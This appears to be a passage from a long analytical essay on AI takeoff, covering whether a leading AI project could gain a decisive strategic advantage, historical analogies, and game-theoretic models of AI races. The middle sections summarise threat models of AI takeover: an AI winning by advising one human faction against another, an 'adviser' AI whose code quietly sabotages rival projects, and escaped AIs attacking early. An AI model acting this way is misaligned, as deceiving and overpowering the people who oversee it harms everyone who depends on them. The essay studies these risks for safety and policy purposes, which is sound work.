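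Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in calendar time with one measured in hoarded ideas. As far as he could tell, none of his many critics had caught the mistake.

Some illustrative numbers show the mistake. Suppose each project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that the next project lacks. The follower needs 3 years to reach the leader's present position. If progress speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and the gap is still 300, the follower needs only 0.3 years. Meanwhile, the lead needed to be decisive falls from 30 years to 3, which is 3,000 ideas at either speed. The leader therefore has a tenth of what it needs both before and after the speed-up. Kokotajlo in effect compared the 3-year lead from the slow period with the 3-year requirement from the fast one.

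The original argument works in one case. In the corrected model, a project's rate of discovery is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. Suppose every project hoards all its ideas and each hoard doubles every year. A leader with 200 ideas is one year ahead of a follower with 100. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800, so the gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the leader is still one year ahead. In general, if hoards grow at a continuous rate *g* and the follower is *τ* years behind, a leader with *x* ideas is ahead by *x*(1 − e^(−*gτ*)) ideas. This gap grows with *x*, while *τ* stays the same.

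Kokotajlo compares two competing AI projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but they stay three seconds apart. Similarly, a lead that stays constant in years can become decisive, because the number of years needed for a decisive lead keeps falling.

Real projects don't keep all their ideas secret, and they learn a great deal from everyone else. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind that provides 90% of the front car's acceleration and pushes the other car just as hard. In an invented example, both projects receive 900 public ideas a year, while the leader adds 100 of its own and the follower adds 90. A 300-idea lead grows to 330 in three years, but the follower, gaining 990 ideas a year, needs only four months to reach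 the point where the leader is now.

Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a 3-year lead throughout takeoff is almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century. He thought this nearly reversed his original conclusion, because the more widely progress is shared, the more leads shrink on their own.

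The correction also has a weakness, because it assumes that a decisive lead is always the same number of ideas. Kokotajlo called his model "a bit janky" and wished for data on whether the years needed for a DSA had fallen in step with faster discovery. The leader's position could be worse than the correction implies, because domination might require twice as many useful ideas as the rival has, rather than 3,000 more. The required lead would then grow as the rival's stock of ideas grew.

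### What could still carry a project ahead

A project that does much of the world's research is better placed to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Kokotajlo thought that if one corporation did 30% of strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, this would probably be enough for a DSA.

On these illustrative numbers, how long a lead must last to become decisive seems to depend on the pace of discovery. A leader with 300 extra ideas needs 2,700 more. Suppose it makes 30% of all discoveries and keeps them secret, while its rivals publish everything. It then needs nine years if the world finds 1,000 ideas a year, or about 11 months if the world finds 10,000. With a 10% share, it needs 27 years or 2.7 years. A 30% share could therefore be decisive quite quickly near the top of Christiano's range of speeds. Near the bottom, takeoff would have to last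 most of a decade for this to happen, and longer if rivals had secrets too.

AI might also speed up technology much more than it speeds up leaking and spying, which depend on people and institutions, as one reader of the retraction suggested. Suppose a project discovers 30 secret ideas a year and loses 30 to rivals, so its hoard doesn't grow. If discovery becomes ten times as fast and losses stay the same, the hoard grows by 270 a year. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter and thought it probably made a DSA more likely than in earlier accelerations, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

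That calculation assumes that ideas leak slowly and steadily. But a thief who copies a project's files can take several years of ideas in an afternoon, and rivals will rediscover ideas faster as research speeds up, so it would be unwise to rely on losses staying at 30.

Who keeps a lead may also depend on money. A project that sells nothing gives up revenue that its competitors will spend on research, but a project can sometimes sell access to a service without revealing how the service works. Kokotajlo lists ways to lengthen a lead, including lobbying for regulations that keep competitors out, attracting talent and investors by being known as the front-runner, and collecting more data as more people use the product.

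Christiano described another route in his contribution to Grace's reading group. AI research could go from a small part of the economy's value to most of it. Other investors would buy in if this happened slowly, but if it happened suddenly and unexpectedly, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them without making a new discovery at the time. Christiano thought this fairly unlikely, and even less likely if people communicate clearly about where AI is heading.

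### Large states and small firms

Some of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Christiano was about who would have the lead. Christiano wrote that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo reports in the *Review* that Christiano's doubts were about smaller organisations such as companies.

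The distinction weakens the 30-year figure, which comes from countries that already made up a large share of the world. One reader of the 2019 essay pointed out that an AI project spending a billion dollars a year had about 1/100,000 of the world's income. To match the present world economy, the project would have to double in size about 17 times, compared with twice for a country that produces a quarter of the world's output.

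Kokotajlo responded that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhand methods, rather than by force. Usually, the company's own AI would have taken over the company first. A lead over other lobbyists might be enough for such a takeover, and calculations about armies would not measure that lead. He cited the conquistadors as precedents.

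### The Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, fell. Francisco Pizarro entered the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that such small forces won with technology that was better, but not overwhelmingly so, and more experience of this kind of conquest. They took rulers hostage, exploited local conflicts and knew when they could get away with breaking their word. He inferred that an AI might not need overwhelmingly better weapons to take over, and might win by advising one human faction against another.

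Historians give the local factions a much larger part. Matthew Restall writes in his essay *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the besieging army. After the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in one battle and executed them, tens of thousands of the besiegers went home, and returned only when the city was weakening. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They supplied food, local knowledge, a place to retreat to and tens of thousands of experienced warriors.

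Disease also mattered. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that the smallpox epidemic of 1519 to 1520 killed 5 to 8 million people. According to the World History Encyclopedia, the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac died of it a few months before the siege. After readers raised the point, Kokotajlo added a caveat that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He removed it after reading three long histories of the subject.

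His best reason for removing disease as a condition is Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. In several battles the enemy had more cannon. But he wanted ports rather than whole empires, his ships were better, and he got more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro did. Albuquerque's case shows that a small force can win without an epidemic, but not that Cortés could have.

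The conquests support one part of Kokotajlo's case well, that a small group can lead a coalition against the dominant power and end up ruling its own allies too. Carballo explains that the allies misjudged this because city-states in the region were used to conquerors who demanded tribute and left local politics and religion alone, while Spain was building an empire of direct rule. People who accept help from an AI could make a similar mistake about what they will get in return.

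The Spanish conquests are much weaker evidence of how long a lead has to be, because nobody can sensibly express the Spanish advantage in years. They were also slower than they look. The thousand or so Spaniards present at the end of the siege of Tenochtitlan were far from controlling Mexico, and Restall counts another 26 years of military campaigns. The Aztecs and Incas had no earlier experience of Europeans, and governments in an unchanged world might be equally unprepared for AGI. In a transformed world, governments would have spent years dealing with AI that lies, bargains and fights, which ought to make a sudden ambush like Pizarro's harder, but they might also be in the kind of disorder that helped the Spanish.

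### European empires and the army of 1939

Europe's longer rise is a better test of whether gradual progress can produce domination. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman writes that Europeans conquered 84% of the globe between 1492 and 1914, and finds that geography, epidemics and the Industrial Revolution don't explain it. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, he instead credits a winner-take-all military contest among European rulers, who developed gunpowder technology further than anyone else, although it originated in China.

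If Hoffman is right, rivalry created Europe's lead and also prevented any one ruler from having it alone. Several states stayed close to the front, divided much of the world among themselves and kept one another in check. Their lead was decisive enough against everyone outside Europe. A few leading AI powers could likewise dominate everyone else without any of them being able to dominate the others, which is easy to overlook if we ask only whether one project will get a DSA.

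No single state has ever been 30 years ahead of the others, so the example here is Kokotajlo's imagined war between the Germany of 1939 and the world of 1910. One reader objected that the time-travelling army would soon stop moving, because Germany depended on trade that would no longer exist and the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would conquer western Europe before it ran out, or reorganise its economy in a year or two and conquer the world then. Neither claimed to be certain, and the 400-point estimate is only a guess.

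The objection is weaker against the forecast about AI, since a leading project would still have the suppliers of its own time. But those suppliers could cut it off. A project that is years ahead in software may depend on chips, electricity and parts from countries that are afraid of it, so it may be less powerful than its lead in software suggests.

The same reader gave the American invasion of Afghanistan as a real example of a war across a technological gap of very roughly the right size, because most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. The United States had an enormous military advantage and still failed politically, so being able to defeat an army doesn't guarantee getting what one wants afterwards.

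### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, but this monopoly did not lead to American rule over the rest of the world. The advantage was smaller than it appears, so this was not a case of a country choosing not to use a decisive advantage.

According to the book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the American arsenal held 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and in 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year and ordered a practice attack, no crew hit its target.

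The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some thought two. The planners expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry slowly with atomic weapons and then raise a large army, since the bombing alone would not win the war.

The monopoly did affect Soviet behaviour. Stalin withdrew from Iran, gave up on occupying part of Japan and restrained communist parties in France and Italy. The chapter attributes some of this caution to fear of the bomb. Yet in 1948 he blockaded Berlin, and when an airlift defeated the blockade, he accepted the result without escalating.

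American restraint also had more than one cause. Gentile describes how the idea of a preventive war against the Soviet Union became widespread after 1945, though leaders spoke of it cryptically because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. President Truman kept the weapons out of military hands in peacetime and for a while hoped for international control. The political scientist George Quester wrote a whole book, which Blackwell reviews in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, on why the United States neither threatened nor attacked the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. Moral reluctance and the prospect of losing Europe both pointed towards restraint, so the episode can't show what a government would do if victory were cheap and certain. (Whether an AI lead could defeat a modern nuclear power is a separate question.)

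The American nuclear monopoly is more informative about how leads end. Kokotajlo had used it as evidence that a lead can survive spying, since the Soviets had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The historian Michael Gordin agrees about the delay but explained it differently in a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council. Spies provided about 1,000 pages of relevant material and one crucial fact, that a plutonium bomb needs an implosion design. Much of the rest was public. The American government had published an official history of the project before the war ended, and Soviet officials translated it and distributed it widely. The bombing of Hiroshima had also shown that a bomb was possible.

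The main bottleneck was uranium, and secrecy did little. Gordin thinks controlling information doesn't work, and that anyone who wants to control nuclear weapons should control the material. Kokotajlo's model is limited because it counts only ideas. A rival can learn nearly everything the leader knows and still be years behind because it lacks ore, factories or, for AI, computing power.

The Americans also had little idea how long their lead would last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* shows that estimates ranged from two years to never. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and knew more of its secrets than anyone, told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Scientists with less secret information tended to give shorter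 estimates and came closer, though partly by luck. The industrial obstacles Groves had in mind were real, but he had not accounted for what Stalin would force people to do. "Five years" remained a popular answer in 1945, 1947 and 1949. An AI developer that plans to use part of its lead for safety work would have the same difficulty estimating that lead, and would have to track several rivals instead of one.

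### A decisive advantage without a sudden takeoff

All these comparisons concern a lead across most of technology. Kaj Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff*, argued that an AI might need to be ahead in only one area, as long as its ability to attack there exceeds humanity's ability to defend. His examples of such "crucial capabilities" include biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. He draws on the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observes that attackers usually benefit from new technology first and that defenders have to succeed every time. A small edge over people might then be enough, and how far intelligence can rise above the human level would matter less.

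Schneier adds that society mostly wins anyway, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it, but he asks whether that will remain true as technology advances. An AI would also need some ability to rebuild after winning. If it runs on electricity from power stations that people operate, killing those people would otherwise be self-defeating. An AI that feels threatened might attack even without this ability. An AI that cares nothing for human life can also use cruder methods than one that has to spare people.

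A transformed world changes both sides of this comparison. One of Sotala's readers noted that as infrastructure becomes more automated, an AI depends less on people and has more systems to attack. But Sotala stresses that how skilled an AI must be to be dangerous depends on the defences of the time, which might improve a great deal after several years of trouble with weaker AI.

An AI could also gain power without attacking. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) counts the gradual transfer of economic control to AI systems as one of four routes to a decisive advantage. The routes can be combined, since an AI that had slowly gained great power could still find a way to increase it suddenly. In one of Sotala's later stories, a technology company follows the advice of a strategic AI that is officially only an adviser. The advice makes the company too powerful for society to stop, and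 code the AI wrote quietly sabotages competing projects.

Sotala describes possibilities without estimating how likely they are, so his work can't replace Kokotajlo's 30%. But it shows that a calculation about years of general progress could miss the lead that matters.

Catastrophe may not require domination either. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a *major strategic advantage* as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning a risk of serious worldwide harm and at least ten million deaths. Many projects could reach this level without any being close to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

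Competition among AIs could make matters worse by pushing them to attack early. An AI with no rivals has good reason to wait until it is sure of winning. One that expects a rival to move first may do better to act at once, even with a poor chance of success, because its chance would only shrink if it waited. In one such scenario, which Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", several escaped systems attack early, fail to take over and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

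## Game-theoretic models of racing

The value of a lead affects how much danger developers will accept to get one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this that later papers on AI races regularly cite. Such models represent the difference between an unchanged and a transformed world with a few parameters, such as how much more the winner gets than the loser, how many developers compete and what they know about one another.

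### One race for one prize

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

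The teams' enmity, *e*, is 0 when a team doesn't care who wins and 1 when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The size of the prize affects *e*, which is close to 1 if the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and the losers expect the worst from it, but much lower if the losers can buy or copy the technology. When the range of capabilities *μ* is small, the teams are nearly equal and cutting corners on safety decides the race.

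If no team knows any capability, including its own, all teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But if it wins, the chance of disaster is *ε* higher, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), and falls to zero once *μ* reaches *en*.

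A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/*k*, up to a maximum of 1. Here *k* = *en* − *e* + 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the level of enmity between them. The most capable team wins. If capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and *μ*, the probability of disaster is 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) when *μ* is below *k*, and *k*^*n*/((*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*) when *μ* is above *k*.

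If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins again, with a safety level of *Δ*/*e* (again at most 1), where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. If it were any safer, the second team would gain by lowering its own safety enough to overtake it. When *μ* is below *e*, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)). For larger *μ*, we add (*μ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*) to this expression.

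Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1. If neither knows its own or the other's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the capabilities are public, at 0.8 and 0.5, the stronger team chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. The average lead is one third, so the overall chance of disaster when capabilities are public is 67%. The table applies the formulas to this case and to two others.

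| What each of two teams knows | Winner's safety level | Disaster, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | Disaster, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | Disaster, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | *μ*/(2*e*) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | *x*/(*e* + 1) | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | *Δ*/*e* | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. So does a wider range of capabilities, because cutting corners then does less to improve a team's chance of winning. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two in the first case, the probabilities of disaster rise to between 80% and 83%. But more teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities and these vary widely. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is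 less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know more. It is safest when they are ignorant, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption of ignorance by pointing out that developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That was more plausible in 2013 than it is now, when companies compare their models on the same tests every month. The result also depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, so no team can see that a rival has become more careful and do the same. Being able to respond this way is the main reason to want information about a rival.

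### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that this fairly represents the argument for racing, then change the payoffs one at a time. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

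| Assumption added at each step | Neither races | One races: the racer gets | One races: the other gets | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning gives a DSA | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is very dangerous for both | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not get a DSA | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has large benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, racing is better against a rival that holds back (4 instead of 3) and against one that races (2 instead of 0). The danger in the second row makes a mutual race worse, but racing is still better in both cases, so the dilemma remains. Shared danger can end the dilemma only if it also worsens the expected outcome for a country that races alone. This could easily happen, since that country might still lose control of its AI.

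Doubt about the prize, shown in the third row, has a larger effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI one step ahead of a rival's would be enough for domination, and suggest that a country might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With these payoffs, though, racing is still never worse than holding back. It is equally good if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a country would have to be certain of its rival's restraint for holding back to be as good as racing.

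Only the last row changes the game completely. It becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each side now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better once *p* exceeds one third. The argument against racing can therefore rest on self-interest, but it must show that mutual restraint is worth more than winning alone, and each side needs some confidence that the other will hold back.

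*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the same change on a continuous scale. Two states each choose either to race to superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be much larger than 1.

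A state will join a pause that its rival is already keeping if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning if both behave alike, *s* is the 0.85 chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and *B* measures how much racing improves the odds (1.5 in the paper's main example). The condition for pausing alone, against a rival that keeps racing, is much harder to meet:

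*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, a mutual pause is stable if the loss from a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win, while pausing alone makes sense only if the loss is more than 8.9 times that value. At *W* = 0.7, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. At *W* = 0.3, a mutual pause is stable however small the loss from a catastrophe, and pausing alone makes sense from about 2.0. Of these models, this one shows most clearly why it matters whether the prize is decisive.

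When states are unequal, the leader's caution can also give the laggard an opening. Suppose the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both behave alike, and the winner takes everything. The leader should then pause even if the laggard does not once *C* reaches about 1.4, but the laggard will race against a pausing leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the world between these values "subversion".

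They also find that technological uncertainty helps, and describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations somebody always wins, and only the winner is uncertain. They cite mostly open letters, polls and safety summits as evidence that governments see the cost as rising, but these are little help in estimating how large decision-makers think *C* is relative to *W*.

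### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

In these two models, a worse catastrophe discourages racing. On Armstrong's scale, the winner's advantage (*W*) and the severity of a catastrophe (*C*) combine into a single enmity of *W*/(1 + *C*), so doubling the severity has much the same effect as reducing the advantage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion.

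Tan imagines two players who could each deploy an AGI worth *V*, at a cost of *I*. With probability *π* it is safe. Otherwise both players lose *D*, whoever deployed it. If the follower gets a share *S* of the value, the payoffs are

- leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), whatever the value of *D*. But the leader's expected value from deploying is positive only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it.

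With *I* = 10, *D* = 1,000, *π* = 0.8 and a payoff of zero for the follower, players deploy as soon as AGI is worth 12.5, although deploying has a negative expected value until AGI is worth 262.5. Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to 512.5 and leaves the first unchanged. Investors facing an uncertain, irreversible decision normally gain by waiting to learn more. Here, a player who waits gives up the prize and is no safer, because the rival's mistake would ruin both of them.

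The result is correct for Tan's comparison, in which a player either deploys now or has the rival deploy now, but this leaves out the most important alternative, which is that both wait. If both could wait, further safety research would raise *π*, and the size of *D* would matter a great deal. Tan contrasts this with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which players decide before the race begins and cooperation is stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from moving first. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. The suicide region therefore applies to players who have stopped believing that they can influence each other, and it is not an independent reason to think they are right.

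A difference of opinion about safety can also be enough to make developers race. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. With *D* = 1,000, deploying first seems to reduce its expected loss by 100, ten times the cost of deployment, so it would rather go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this the saviour premium. If each developer thinks its own AGI is safer, both hurry, and greater fear of a catastrophe makes them hurry more.

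In a transformed world, weaker AI is expected to provide warnings. Tan argues that an accident which raises everyone's estimate of *D* leaves the incentive to deploy unchanged, or strengthens it through the saviour premium, unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. Governments could require a developer to deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys without safety certification, or make the winner share its gains. With the numbers above, players would wait as long as their joint interest requires only if the follower received about 49% of the value. Tan argues only against relying on fear alone, so a warning would still be useful if it led to such measures or persuaded both sides to wait.

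### Restraint that a rival can see

The disagreement about deterrence is largely about whether a developer that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too. To answer this, a model must let developers make more than one decision. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore removes the finish line from the race. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each can change its speed of development at any time, from zero to a maximum of one.

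Meanwhile a safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparation, rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, may jump at the threshold and never falls as the distance above it grows. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

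Each firm's profit is exp(*αA* − *βA′*), where *A* is its own capability, *A′* is its rival's, and *α* is larger than *β*. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that slows to the threshold's speed alone loses (1 − *g*)*α* of its growth. These two quantities divide the possibilities into three regions:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and pacing forever is not. The danger is too small to outweigh the extra growth even if both firms could trust each other.
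- Between the two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm does best by doing what its rival does.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, since a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

The hazard can vary, so the comparison uses the constant hazard that would make an endless race equally valuable. In one of the paper's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the borders are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level at the threshold, each firm's profits are worth 0.40 if they pace together and 0.34 if they race. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by continuing to race. This gain of about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing, even though the race lowers each firm's profits by much more.

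Greater danger favours pacing here, which is the reverse of Tan's result. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing. The leader has to give up its lead, however, because the follower keeps racing until it catches up. If safety is too far behind, waiting for it takes so long and is so dangerous that the leader prefers to race forever. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if it starts before the frontier has moved far beyond what anyone can make safe.

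The firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away, but this works only if each notices in time. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. If the hazard is below the lower border, pacing fails even with no delay, and if it is above the upper border, pacing survives any delay. At hazards in between, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard everywhere above the threshold, the longest tolerable delay is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, so greater danger can make up for some secrecy.

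*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, studies a harsher case, where stopping is permanent and the danger comes from developing the technology rather than having it. For example, a firm continues if another month of work would raise its future profits by 2%, with its rival's technology held fixed, and carries a 1% chance of disaster. Once the chance reaches 2%, the firm would stop if its rival had stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops there knows the other will follow.

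The argument fails when firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops may give up profits for a long time while its rival continues and keeps both of them in danger. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops, and disaster is then certain eventually. With quicker detection, both firms do stop, but each prefers to stop second, so both stop too late, by roughly the time it takes to detect a stop.

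In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome depends on trust as well as detection, because each firm may suspect that its rival is of a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium leads to disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. With high trust, two rational firms will very probably stop. Better detection can make things worse in the middle range, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Only still faster detection restores the incentive to do so.

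These results are compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous. That finding concerns knowledge of a rival's capability, which lets a team judge how much it must risk to win, whereas these results concern knowledge of a rival's actions, which lets a firm hold back on condition that the rival does too. A monitoring system would usually reveal both. Tan expects monitoring to calm developers while everyone is far from AGI, then to cause a sprint near the end, when a laggard learns that it is about to lose everything. Quick confirmation that others have slowed down would therefore be the most helpful form of verification, provided that the prize for breaking away is not decisive.

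### How much each incentive contributes

None of this measures how large the incentives are. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate them for three AI companies during a takeoff that begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

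Gan asks how much safety a company must gain from one more month of delay before it accepts the month. The measure is cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger over the whole takeoff (a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe). A rule that binds all three companies would accept any month that cuts the total by at least 0.25 hundredths, which is simply the cost of receiving profits a month later. A racing company demands 8.25 hundredths, 33 times as much. The figure has three parts:

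- 0.25 for the delay in its profits.
- 0.50 because it counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds for the industry.
- 7.5 for the contest, meaning the better chance of winning that an earlier arrival brings.

In general, the total is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and *κ* is how sensitive the odds are to arriving early. The table shows the implications for speed and risk.

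| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
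| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that separate racing from a common rule, or 91% of the gap. If each company first has to count all the danger it causes, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the incentives multiply each other: a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger needs only a third as much private incentive to accept it.

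These numbers are much less certain than they look. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's worked example of a takeoff, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing companies would spend 50% on research. Gan therefore assumed the companies' speed, and the 7.5 is whatever the other two parts don't explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a racing company demands only 1.7 hundredths, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. The general pattern is more reliable than the figures, because discounting by a few per cent a year is a weak reason to hurry towards something so dangerous.

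One company's restraint achieves little on its own. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Extra safety work also loses some of its effect, because safer companies race harder. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies increase research to 75% and the risk is still 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no limits on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

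Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if each published every capability finding immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would advance the frontier and raise the danger for all of them. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Full, immediate publication is much less attractive as a policy than as a demonstration that companies race because they hope to be ahead.

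### Repeated and partial prizes

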